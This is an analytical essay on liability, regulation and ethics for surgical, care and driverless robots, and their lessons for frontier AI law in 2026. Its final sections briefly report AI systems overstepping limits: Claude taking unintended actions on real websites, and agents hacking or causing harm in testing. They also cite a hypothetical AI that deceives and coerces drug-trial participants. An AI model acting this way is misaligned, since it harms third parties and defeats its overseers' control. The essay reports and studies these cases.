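The FDA's database of adverse events covers many more operations than lawsuits do, but in less detail. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used software to search it for reports about robots for keyhole surgery, mainly da Vinci. They found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period.

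| Problem | Reports | Filed as injuries | Filed as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Damaged tip covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved unintentionally or did not work | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Video problems | 275 | 18 | 0 |

(Some reports appear in more than one row.)

Dividing these reports by the number of operations does not give a reliable rate of harm. The database contains about 0.5 malfunctions per 100 operations, whereas studies by individual hospitals found an average of three. If the hospitals' rate held nationally, there would have been about 52,000 malfunctions instead of the 8,061 reported. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower limits.

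The number of reports per year also rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations rose tenfold. Intuitive changed its reporting practices in 2012, and news coverage and FDA concern probably prompted more reports the next year. Many reports leave the cause unclear. Of 86 deaths reported by 2012, the people filing the reports attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery and gave no usable cause for nearly a third. The database has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients who died after robotic operations would have survived conventional ones.

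From 2007 on, reported injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Newer robots and better instructions may have made little difference, but fuller reporting or harder operations could also have hidden an improvement. The rate of reported arcing also stayed roughly constant. This is only weak evidence that the 2011 advice on tip covers didn't help, because the researchers plotted cumulative rates, which respond slowly to a recent change.

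The same limits apply to newer robots for hip replacement. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failure during the operation accounted for 56% of the events.

### Why surgeons remain in control

Robodoc milled bone by itself in 1992, yet da Vinci still depends on a surgeon at the console. In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for robots' autonomy. At level 0, the robot only follows a person's movements. At level 1, it gives some guidance or assistance while the person keeps control. At level 2, it performs a specific task that a person starts. At level 3, it proposes a plan for a person to approve, at level 4 it makes medical decisions under supervision, and at level 5 it performs a whole operation without a human. On this scale, da Vinci is close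 to the bottom and Robodoc was at about level 2.

Researchers have gone further in the laboratory. In July 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained on videos of surgeons had carried out one phase of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without a person steering it. The robot identified, clipped and cut the duct and artery. The organs were not in living animals, so it did not have to deal with bleeding or breathing.

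Liability gives manufacturers a reason to keep surgeons in charge. In most of the 61 American malpractice cases in the review by Keenan and colleagues, the plaintiffs alleged negligent surgery. The review also lists a 2022 hysterectomy case in which the patient died from an undetected bowel leak. The verdict awarded $1.2 million and divided the blame among the surgeon, a staffing agency and the hospital. In 2013 David Samadi, a surgeon who had done more than 4,500 robotic prostate operations, defended da Vinci by saying that the robot does not perform the surgery. The manufacturer of an autonomous robot could not use that defence, just as the maker of a driverless car cannot blame a driver.

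However, technical difficulty explains the pattern better. Bone is rigid, so surgeons could hold it still and Robodoc could follow a plan made from an earlier scan. Soft tissue moves and changes shape as the surgeon cuts it, and a sudden bleed may require a new plan within seconds. Da Vinci also gave surgeons no physical sense of how hard they were pressing on tissue until Intuitive released a new model in 2024.

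If fear of lawsuits had been the main obstacle, companies would probably have offered more autonomous surgery where that threat was weaker. In the 1990s, German hospitals could buy robots without clinical trials, and injured patients there found it hard to win in court. Yet ISS and its German competitor Maquet both sold robots that milled bone, not robots that operated on soft tissue. The Johns Hopkins team faced no risk of a malpractice suit when its robot worked on a pig's gallbladder, but the robot still performed only part of an operation. Liability may matter more once a robot can complete an operation on a living patient, because a company will then have to decide whether to sell it.

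## Care robots and what ethical scrutiny changed

Most care robots do nothing as dangerous as surgery. Criticism of them was widespread, but much of it had no legal force. The robotics researcher Prescott reports that in a 2012 European Union survey, 60% of respondents wanted to ban robots from caring for children, old people and disabled people, while only 7% wanted to ban military robots. Care robots are therefore a test of whether disapproval can change or delay a machine without court action.

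### What the critics objected to

Amanda and Noel Sharkey describe six concerns about care robots in *Granny and the robots*. Old people could lose human contact and privacy. A robot that moved them about might make them feel like objects, and one that stopped them from taking risks would restrict their liberty. A person with dementia might believe that a robot pet was alive, which the Sharkeys discuss as deception and infantilisation. They also ask when an old person should control a robot, since a confused owner could order it to do something harmful.

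Robert and Linda Sparrow went further in *In the Hands of Machines* (2006), calling it "not only misguided, but actually unethical" to replace real company with robots. They also predicted that, because care homes are short of money, robots would reduce the time residents spent with other people, even if the robots only took over chores.

Some aims of good care conflict. In *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) used the views of older people and their carers to examine what happens when a home robot also monitors its owner. For example, a robot that can tell a daughter that her father has fallen could also tell her that he has started smoking again.

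In 2013 the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe proposed a way for designers to deal with such problems before building anything. They would start from one task in one place, list everyone involved, and ask how a robot would affect four elements of good care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. For example, an autonomous robot that lifts patients out of bed spares the nurse's back, but it also removes a moment when nurse and patient touch and talk. A powered suit worn by the nurse supplies the same strength and keeps the two in contact. Designers using the method would favour the suit even if both machines lifted equally safely.

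### Few designs that visibly changed

Van Wynsberghe's argument can't have been the reason the Japanese company Cyberdyne later sold a powered suit for carers, because it had been developing such suits since 2004. Documented cases of a company redesigning a care robot because of ethical criticism are very rare. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a January 2026 thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt was still working out how engineers could put van Wynsberghe's method into practice.

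The criticism had a clearer effect on guidance. Under BS 8611, a British standard published in 2016, designers should assess ethical hazards such as deception as well as physical ones, but the standard is voluntary. Companies may also have dropped some ideas early without leaving a public record.

Buyers may worry about different things from philosophers. When researchers asked 67 adults about companion robots, 39 said they would have bought one for an older relative, and those who wouldn't often gave cost as the reason. The sample was small, but people who dislike the idea of robots in care may feel differently about a specific robot for their own relative.

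### Japan's zones, test centre and standard

Japanese officials focused on permission to test and on physical safety. *Intersection of “Tokku” Special Zone, Robots, and the Law* (Weng, Sugahara and colleagues, 2015) traces the country's special zones for robots to 2003, when Fukuoka set up the first in the world. A laboratory at Waseda University used it to test two-legged robots on public roads. Nobody had written traffic rules for such robots. By 2015, Osaka, Gifu, Kanagawa and Tsukuba also had zones, according to *Japanese Public Policy for Robots and Regulation* (Weng, 2015).

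A zone ties approval to a place rather than a design, as Canada's permission for Amazon's drones did. The zones probably mattered less for robots used only inside nursing homes, because traffic law does not apply there.

Makers of those robots needed a way to show that their machines were safe. A national research agency, NEDO, ran a project on robots for daily life, and a test centre opened in Tsukuba in 2010. Engineers tested robots for stability, durability and the effects of a collision. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, members of the NEDO project also drafted the international safety standard ISO 13482 and led the discussions that produced it.

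ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) covers three kinds of robot: mobile servants, machines that physically assist people, and machines that carry them. It excludes medical, industrial, military and flying robots, and anything that travels at 20 kilometres an hour or more. The maker first lists the hazards, including those from batteries, heat, vibration and wear, and estimates the risk from each. It then removes what risks it can through design, for example by fitting a weaker motor. For the rest, it adds protective measures such as an emergency stop, limits on speed and force, or sensors that prevent collisions. Finally, it has to check that the measures work and tell users about any remaining risks.

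| Product | Maker | What it does | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Cyberdyne | Powered legs that help a person move | February 2013, under the draft |
| Resyone | Panasonic | Bed that converts into a wheelchair | February 2014 |
| HAL for Care Support | Cyberdyne | Supports a carer's lower back | Autumn 2014 |
| Robot Assist Walker | RT Works | Powered walking frame | July 2015 |
| Walking Assist | Honda | Helps a person walk | July 2015 |
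| HOSPI | Panasonic | Carries items around a hospital | April 2016 |

The standard does not seem to have delayed HAL, since a Japanese certification body approved the suit a year before the final text appeared (*Japan robot suit gets global safety certificate* (2013)). Cyberdyne (2014) said data from the NEDO project helped it certify its later suits. Panasonic (2016) obtained a new Japanese certificate for HOSPI at the same time as the international one.

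Companies seeking certification knew which steps to follow but not exactly how safe their robots had to be. The engineers who took the convertible bed through the process complained that the standard gave no concrete values and that the rules for the bed's control system were hard to interpret. The standard also deals mainly with physical hazards, so a robot pet could satisfy it and still deceive someone with dementia.

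### Why one care home gave its robots back

Certified robots still had to be useful. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots: Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, a furry robot seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that led exercises. In the AAGE interview *Relatives and Robots*, he describes the attempt as a failure.

Many carers were reluctant to use Hug to lift residents, although 86% of the home's staff complained of back pain and they had to lift some residents eight times a day. Wheeling the machine from room to room took time, and staff used the time spent lifting residents themselves to joke with them and reassure them. Staff also had to supervise Paro and Pepper. Wright concluded that the robots gave carers more tasks, made parts of the job less skilled and raised the home's costs.

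The Sparrows had predicted that robots would reduce human contact because managers would cut staff, but in this home the robots reduced it by taking up the staff's time. The carers shared the critics' concern about lost contact, and their reluctance affected whether the home used the robots. Ethical objections may thus have had more influence through carers' actions than through philosophers' publications.

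One home can't represent a country, and Paro may have helped disabled residents more than the staff or Wright recognised. In a larger trial, published in 2017 by Wendy Moyle and colleagues, 415 Australian care-home residents with dementia received Paro, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or their usual care. Paro improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but did better than the switched-off seal only at holding residents' attention. If a soft toy provides much of the benefit, a home has little reason to pay thousands of dollars for a robot.

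Price alone does not explain the slow adoption either. By financial year 2018, 36 of Japan's 47 prefectures were subsidising care robots. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service sector* (2021) reports that the share of nursing homes using any robot rose from 17.6% in 2016 to 26%, but about three-quarters of homes still had none.

Liability plays little part in Wright's explanation, which concerns time, cost and the nature of the work. It could still have had a hidden influence during design, if makers who feared injuring frail residents built machines that staff then rejected as slow and cumbersome. On the available evidence, though, the robots' limited usefulness is the better explanation.

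### Whom a driverless car should hit

The ethical debate about driverless cars drew much more attention and focused on one rare event, where a car cannot avoid hitting someone but can choose whom. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six surveys of Americans on such cases. In one of them, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But respondents said they would rather buy a car that protected its passengers.

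They also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and his co-authors concluded that if driverless cars are safer overall, a rule meant to save lives in rare dilemmas could increase total deaths by putting buyers off. An ethical rule would then be delaying adoption, but the figures come from imagined purchases of a product nobody could buy. Robotaxi passengers also buy a ride rather than a car, and may never ask how the car would behave in a dilemma.

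The Moral Machine, a website that some of the same researchers helped to create, asked visitors to choose between two possible crashes and collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that respondents strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

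The website's visitors had chosen to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. The website also forced them to choose between victims. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed that when people could ask the car to treat everyone equally, most did. The survey therefore doesn't show that the public wants cars to treat people differently by age.

### The German commission's answer

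Germany's transport ministry, then known as BMVI, appointed 14 people to an ethics commission in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the commission. Its members included philosophers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's 20 rules appear in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

Most of the rules are about ordinary safety and responsibility. Under them, governments should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Manufacturers must prevent dangerous situations, make clear at all times who is driving, and avoid abruptly handing control back to a person. The commission illustrated its concern for freedom with a care robot, which may lay out a patient's medicine but should not force the patient to take it.

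If a crash is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to property or animals to protect people. It must never choose between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. Those who create the risk of driving may not sacrifice uninvolved people, so a car could not save its passengers by swerving into someone on the pavement. But passengers have no duty to die for others either. "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", said Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*.

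The hardest question was whether the number of people harmed should matter. The commission thought a general program to reduce casualties could be acceptable if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared this with vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

Suppose that 100 times a year a car must either hit two people ahead or swerve and hit one, and that everyone it hits dies (all figures are invented). If ten million road users are equally likely to be in any of these positions, swerving cuts each person's yearly risk from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the lone person is always one of a million cyclists and the pairs are always in cars. Swerving then raises a cyclist's risk from zero to 1 in 10,000. It still halves deaths, but it no longer benefits everyone.

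Even so, the commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. Its members could not agree about cases where everyone is already in danger and the car can only affect how many are saved. Germany's constitutional court had ruled in 2006 that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, and the commission largely followed that judgment.

### From the rules into law

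The German cabinet adopted a plan to implement the commission's results, according to Traffic Technology Today. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) find several of the commission's rules in Germany's 2021 statute. Lütge helped write the rules, so he had an interest in concluding that they mattered, but readers can easily check the similarities. The European Commission then included some of the rules in its 2022 technical requirements for fully automated vehicles.

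| Ethics commission, 2017 | German act, 2021 | European requirements, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Put people before animals and property | Human life has the highest priority | Human life has the highest priority |
| Ignore age, sex and similar features | No weighting by personal characteristics | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| Do not sacrifice people who are not involved | No separate clause | People outside the car matter no less than those inside |
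| Reach a safe condition without human help | The car must be able to stop in the safest possible place | The car must be able to perform a similar manoeuvre |
| Do not trade one life against others | Not settled | Not settled |

The European clause on personal characteristics matches the German one almost word for word, so the German clause almost certainly influenced it. German lawmakers might have written a similar clause without the ethics commission, given the constitutional court's ruling. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added tests for cars that park themselves and left the clauses on unavoidable crashes unchanged.

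The German act still leaves some uncertainty because, as Kriebitz and colleagues point out, it does not define "personal characteristics". A lawyer could ask whether breaking a traffic rule counts as one, and so whether a car may hit a jaywalker to spare someone crossing legally.

Other countries have given different or vaguer answers. Under China's 2025 guideline, human life comes first and developers should minimise harm when a crash is unavoidable, according to Li (2025), in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*. In Japan, IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles* analyse sample crashes under criminal law and, in one, treat a choice that minimises overall harm as lawful. The German commission considered any killing by an automated car to be wrong, though it said a manufacturer that had taken all reasonable steps to prevent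 such deaths should not be liable. A company that sells in both Japan and Germany might need legal advice on whether the same code is lawful in each.

The effect on engineering is harder to trace. In October 2016 a Mercedes safety manager, Christoph von Hugo, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that the company's cars would save the people inside. After public criticism, Daimler, which owned Mercedes, said that neither programmers nor cars were entitled to weigh lives. The company changed its public position, but outsiders could not tell whether it changed any software. Mercedes's Drive Pilot later gave drivers time to take over, in line with the commission's rule against abrupt handovers, but research on autopilots already supported giving them that time.

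### Distraction or useful work

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2017 that the dilemmas were irrelevant in practice, because human drivers almost never have to choose which group of people to hit. Known crashes support this. Uber's car failed to recognise that Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road, and Cruise's did not detect the woman underneath it. Neither car was choosing between victims, and a car that can't tell a pedestrian from a bicycle can't judge which of two people is older. The German commission itself acknowledged that no car could yet predict the results of a crash reliably enough to compare them.

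Press coverage did favour the dilemmas. Only a few of the commission's 20 rules deal with unavoidable crashes, but IBTimes UK used one of them for its headline, *Driverless cars must kill animals and damage property before injuring humans*. It is much harder to show that the debate took engineers away from ordinary safety. Uber lacked a safety division because of how its managers ran the company. The European technical requirements contain two sentences on choosing between people, in an annex of 12 sections, most of them on matters such as braking, sensors and breakdowns.

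There is also little sign that the ethical debate delayed autonomous cars. In 2016 NHTSA asked American developers to explain how their cars would handle ethical conflicts, but it dropped the question from its guidance the next year. Waymo opened its Phoenix service without an official answer to it.

The rules are at least partly usable, because an engineer can leave age and sex out of a program that chooses between collisions. The car may still need to recognise children so that it can slow down early, since they run into the road without warning. European law allows for this by directing developers to consider how vulnerable different road users are.

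There is weaker evidence that ethical scrutiny produced public trust. In 2022, nearly five years after the commission reported, Kriebitz and colleagues wrote that media coverage still swung between scandal and science fiction. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the United Nations forum that adopted global rules for automated driving in June 2026 also hoped to strengthen trust, but through common safety requirements and a shared way of testing them.

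Researchers have since turned to a more common ethical problem, which is how a car should divide small risks among road users. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report for the European Commission, covers road safety, privacy, fairness and responsibility for crashes. When a car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, moving half a metre away from the lorry makes the car's passengers slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. A fleet may do this thousands of times a day. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula specifies how much room a car must leave, but someone still has to decide how much risk the cyclist should bear.

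## What the record suggests for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face two kinds of legal uncertainty. They often can't tell who will pay if their products cause harm, a problem they share with driverless-car companies. Like drone companies, they have also had to wait for American officials to approve a launch, and didn't know what evidence the officials would consider enough.

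### The law at the end of 2026

Eight American states sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They allege, for example, that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Private plaintiffs have brought dozens more suits.

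Many of the states' claims concern what OpenAI told the public. If a court finds that OpenAI misled parents, other developers will learn what they can't advertise, but not how safe a model has to be. Iowa also brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays when an agent causes damage or how careful its developer must be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

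Members of Congress have proposed laws to settle some of these points. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a Senate bill on hacking by AI agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a House draft on lawsuits by third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals. None of these five proposals had become law by early December.

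| Proposal | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for developers and operators when agents hack |
| CLAIM Act draft | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Binding safety standards, government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release |
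| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

President Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by the former government lawyer Brian Egan, calls the controls unprecedented. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for such models in August but did not publish it. *The Many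 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two are not independent assessments.

Europe has clearer rules for some injuries. The new product liability directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, makes developers strictly liable for defects that cause physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or loss of personal data. Businesses can't claim under it, though, and a developer can escape liability by proving it had not yet put the product on the market. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers during a test, the company would have to rely on national law and usually prove fault.

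The European Commission's 2022 AI liability proposal would have made claims like that company's easier by letting courts presume that a developer's breach of a relevant duty of care caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that agents that caused harm during testing have since revived the debate, and includes an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left.

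### Changes after lawsuits and disclosures

There is reasonable evidence that AI companies redesign products after they are sued. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new protections for minors the same day, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company. It launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, two months after Florida's suit.

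The timing fits the theory that lawsuits encourage safety work, but other pressures arrived with the suits. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the next month. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators and news reports when it announced its ban. No study has compared companies that faced suits with similar ones that didn't, the way Galasso and Luo did for medical devices, and no one has published injury counts from before and after the changes.

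Galasso and Luo found a sharp fall in new products among device makers, but there is no obvious counterpart in AI. The states accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next. An AI company that paused releases during seven years of litigation would be selling an outdated model, so competition may make it harder for an AI company to wait than for a maker of hip implants.

Companies have also changed their practices after revealing what their agents did. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The day Anthropic disclosed this, Trump's AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. Reporting the actions had also hurt Anthropic's reputation, so expected legal damages were only one of several reasons to act.

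However, what a company discloses can be used against it in a lawsuit. The states cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence against the company. Lawyers also searched the FDA's database of reports for cases against device makers, but device makers had to file those reports. If AI companies can choose what to reveal, a lawsuit based on a voluntary disclosure gives other companies a reason to keep quiet.

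### A wait for whoever comes first

Stern found that the first medical device of a new kind waited longer than later ones, and the same may be true of AI models. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and it was the first company to face controls. The government lifted them after nearly three weeks. OpenAI then waited 12 days, from 26 June to 8 July, for approval to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

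Two cases can't establish a pattern, especially since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over defence contracts. An official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both waits were also much shorter than the extra seven months for a new kind of device, though a few weeks matter more when a rival may release a better model within months.

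More worryingly, the second company could learn little from the first. When the FDA published its criteria for drug-coated stents, every later applicant could read them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the AI process was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS). RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to the limited launch but objected to making such a process the long-term default. A company in this position can run more tests, but it doesn't know which ones would shorten the wait.

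### Products that skipped Europe

Uber moved its cars to Arizona, but AI companies have more often kept their laboratories where they were and withheld products from places with stricter rules. Google released its chatbot Bard in the European Union in July 2023, almost four months after its release in Britain and the United States, following discussions with Irish regulators about privacy. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming image-processing model in the EU because regulation there was "unpredictable". Apple delayed several AI features there the same year and blamed European competition law.

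Meta's statement is direct evidence that a company withheld a product and blamed legal uncertainty. But it concerned privacy law rather than liability for injuries, and companies that dislike a law have a reason to exaggerate its effects. Nobody has measured whether Europeans were safer without the missing features.

The evidence that developers themselves move is weaker. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California safety bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving would achieve nothing because it covered any company doing business in California. The governor vetoed SB 1047, so neither claim was tested. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

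AI customers can switch to a foreign provider much more easily than a laboratory can relocate. Someone in Phoenix can switch to a Chinese model in minutes, but can't hail a robotaxi that operates only in Shenzhen. RANE warns that American controls could help Chinese developers win customers abroad. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction on Anthropic was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

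### Responsibility in the small print

AI companies use contracts to place responsibility on customers, much as Tesla relied on its warnings to drivers. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI told users to check the model's output and limited its liability to each user to the greater of $100 or the past year's fees. In its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI blamed their son's "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent.

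A business may also have to pay for the mistakes of a chatbot it deploys. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

However, AI companies have accepted liability when customers demanded it. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to cover some business customers' costs if copyright owners sued those customers over a model's output. Like Mercedes with Drive Pilot, they attached conditions. Large customers can bargain for such a promise, but a stranger whose computer an AI agent breaks into can't, because they have no contract with the company.

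A person supervising an AI agent may face the same problem as McGee did in his Tesla. If the agent asks permission for every step, its user soon starts clicking "yes" without reading. If one of those steps causes harm, the record will show that a human approved it. Developers could design fewer, clearer requests for approval, but they have less reason to do so if courts treat every click as consent.

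The SAFE AI Act draft would make it harder for developers to shift blame in this way, because they would be liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties. If a user asked an agent to collect some data and it broke into a server to get them, the developer would probably pay. If the user had asked for the break-in, it would have been intended, at least by the user. Courts would still have to decide when a vague instruction counts as a request, and according to Eastland, they have little to guide them.

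### When a government switches a model off

Withdrawing permission has produced the fastest known changes in AI products, as it did in a different way for Cruise. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form for people to object to the use of their data in training. Most plaintiffs would have waited longer than four weeks for a first hearing. Three years after the Italian order, Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards before the American government lifted its export controls.

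Changes made quickly were not necessarily worth making. An age check that asks for a date of birth is easy to get around. The American order covered foreign nationals, but Cody explains that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not tell users' nationalities in real time.

A government can also abuse this power, particularly if it has published no criteria. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could let a favoured company release a model while blocking its competitor. Just Security notes that a mandatory permit scheme would need a basis in statute. California's motor vehicle department, by contrast, had published its permit rules and gave a reason for suspending Cruise.

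### Where the comparison breaks down

A driverless car works on mapped streets, where a regulator can stop it. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can also withdraw it, probably faster than Waymo can recall its taxis. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the developer then loses control of the model. A court can still order the developer to pay damages, but neither of them can recall the copies.

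Courts also have a harder time judging a design that serves many purposes. In a case about a car that hit a cyclist, an expert can propose a better sensor and estimate its cost. A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would avoid some terrible replies, but it would also turn away people who wanted help. Under the risk-utility test, a jury would need to consider both the people harmed by such replies and the people turned away, although only the first group would be represented in court.

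Frontier AI also has no equivalent of Waymo's comparison with human drivers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people a week based on the 800 million weekly users it then claimed. The figure doesn't show whether talking to ChatGPT made those people more or less likely to hurt themselves. That would require knowing what they would have done otherwise, such as calling a friend, seeing a doctor or searching the internet.

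AI companies could measure safety better than car makers in one respect. They can randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot in the same week and compare the results, without the differences in streets and weather that complicate crash statistics. Companies routinely run such experiments to improve their products, but they usually keep the results private, and the experiments can miss harms that appear only months later or affect people who never used the product.

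Cars and AI models differ most in how bad the worst accident could be. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage could exceed the assets of any company. The bankruptcy limit, which mattered mainly for small robot makers, would then apply to the richest developers too.

### Punishing near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this limit in 2024. Some accidents cause modest harm but show that something far worse could have happened. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and they fall ill. Besides compensating the patients for their injuries, the company would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same flaw might have caused, because nobody could collect damages after such a catastrophe.

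Suppose a model has a flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $10 billion (all figures are invented). Its developer has $1 trillion in assets and can't pay more than that, so it counts only $1 billion of the expected loss. If the flaw will also cause about 20 small accidents, courts could make up the missing $9 billion by adding $450 million to the damages for each one. The developer would then have a reason to remove the flaw before any catastrophe.

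The developer might instead prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil therefore wants the extra damages to depend on how closely the two are connected, so that a company gains most from precautions that reduce both. A court would have to estimate that connection and the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts on AI risk disagree about that chance by far more than a factor of ten.

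American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in 2007 that a jury may not use them to punish harm to people outside the case. If each small accident in the example caused $1 million in harm, Weil's award would be 450 times the compensation. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses if the penalties for them were large.

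### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, and other scholars have looked to nuclear power as a model. American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident they all pay into a shared fund, so each has a financial interest in how carefully the others work. The law also caps their total liability, which leaves the public to bear any loss above the cap.

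An insurer could make a frontier developer safer by charging less for good precautions, but it would have to know which precautions are good. Car insurers can learn this from many years of claims, whereas no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Some insurers have tried to avoid even ordinary AI risks. In 2025 several, including WR Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. One flaw in a model can also affect all its customers on the same day. Compulsory cover is therefore more plausible for limited harms, such as an AI agent damaging another company's data, than for a pandemic.

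### Protection for firms that meet a standard

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a stated standard. The policy writer Dean Ball, who publishes Hyperdimensional, worries that juries would otherwise set technical rules case by case. In 2025 he proposed that governments license private bodies to write standards and inspect developers. Developers who passed would get protection from claims over their users' misuse. A Californian bill introduced that year, SB 813, took a similar approach but stalled.

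Dawid and Muehlheusser's model suggests that such a standard would speed up safety work at first but weaken the incentive to improve once a company qualified. Critics of private certification add that developers may choose the most lenient inspector and that inspectors depend on developers' fees.

Britain could measure driverless cars against a human driver, but a standard for frontier AI would have to rely on tests that may be out of date within a year. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if it expired regularly and covered only the risks that inspectors had tested.

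### Preemption in return for a safety case

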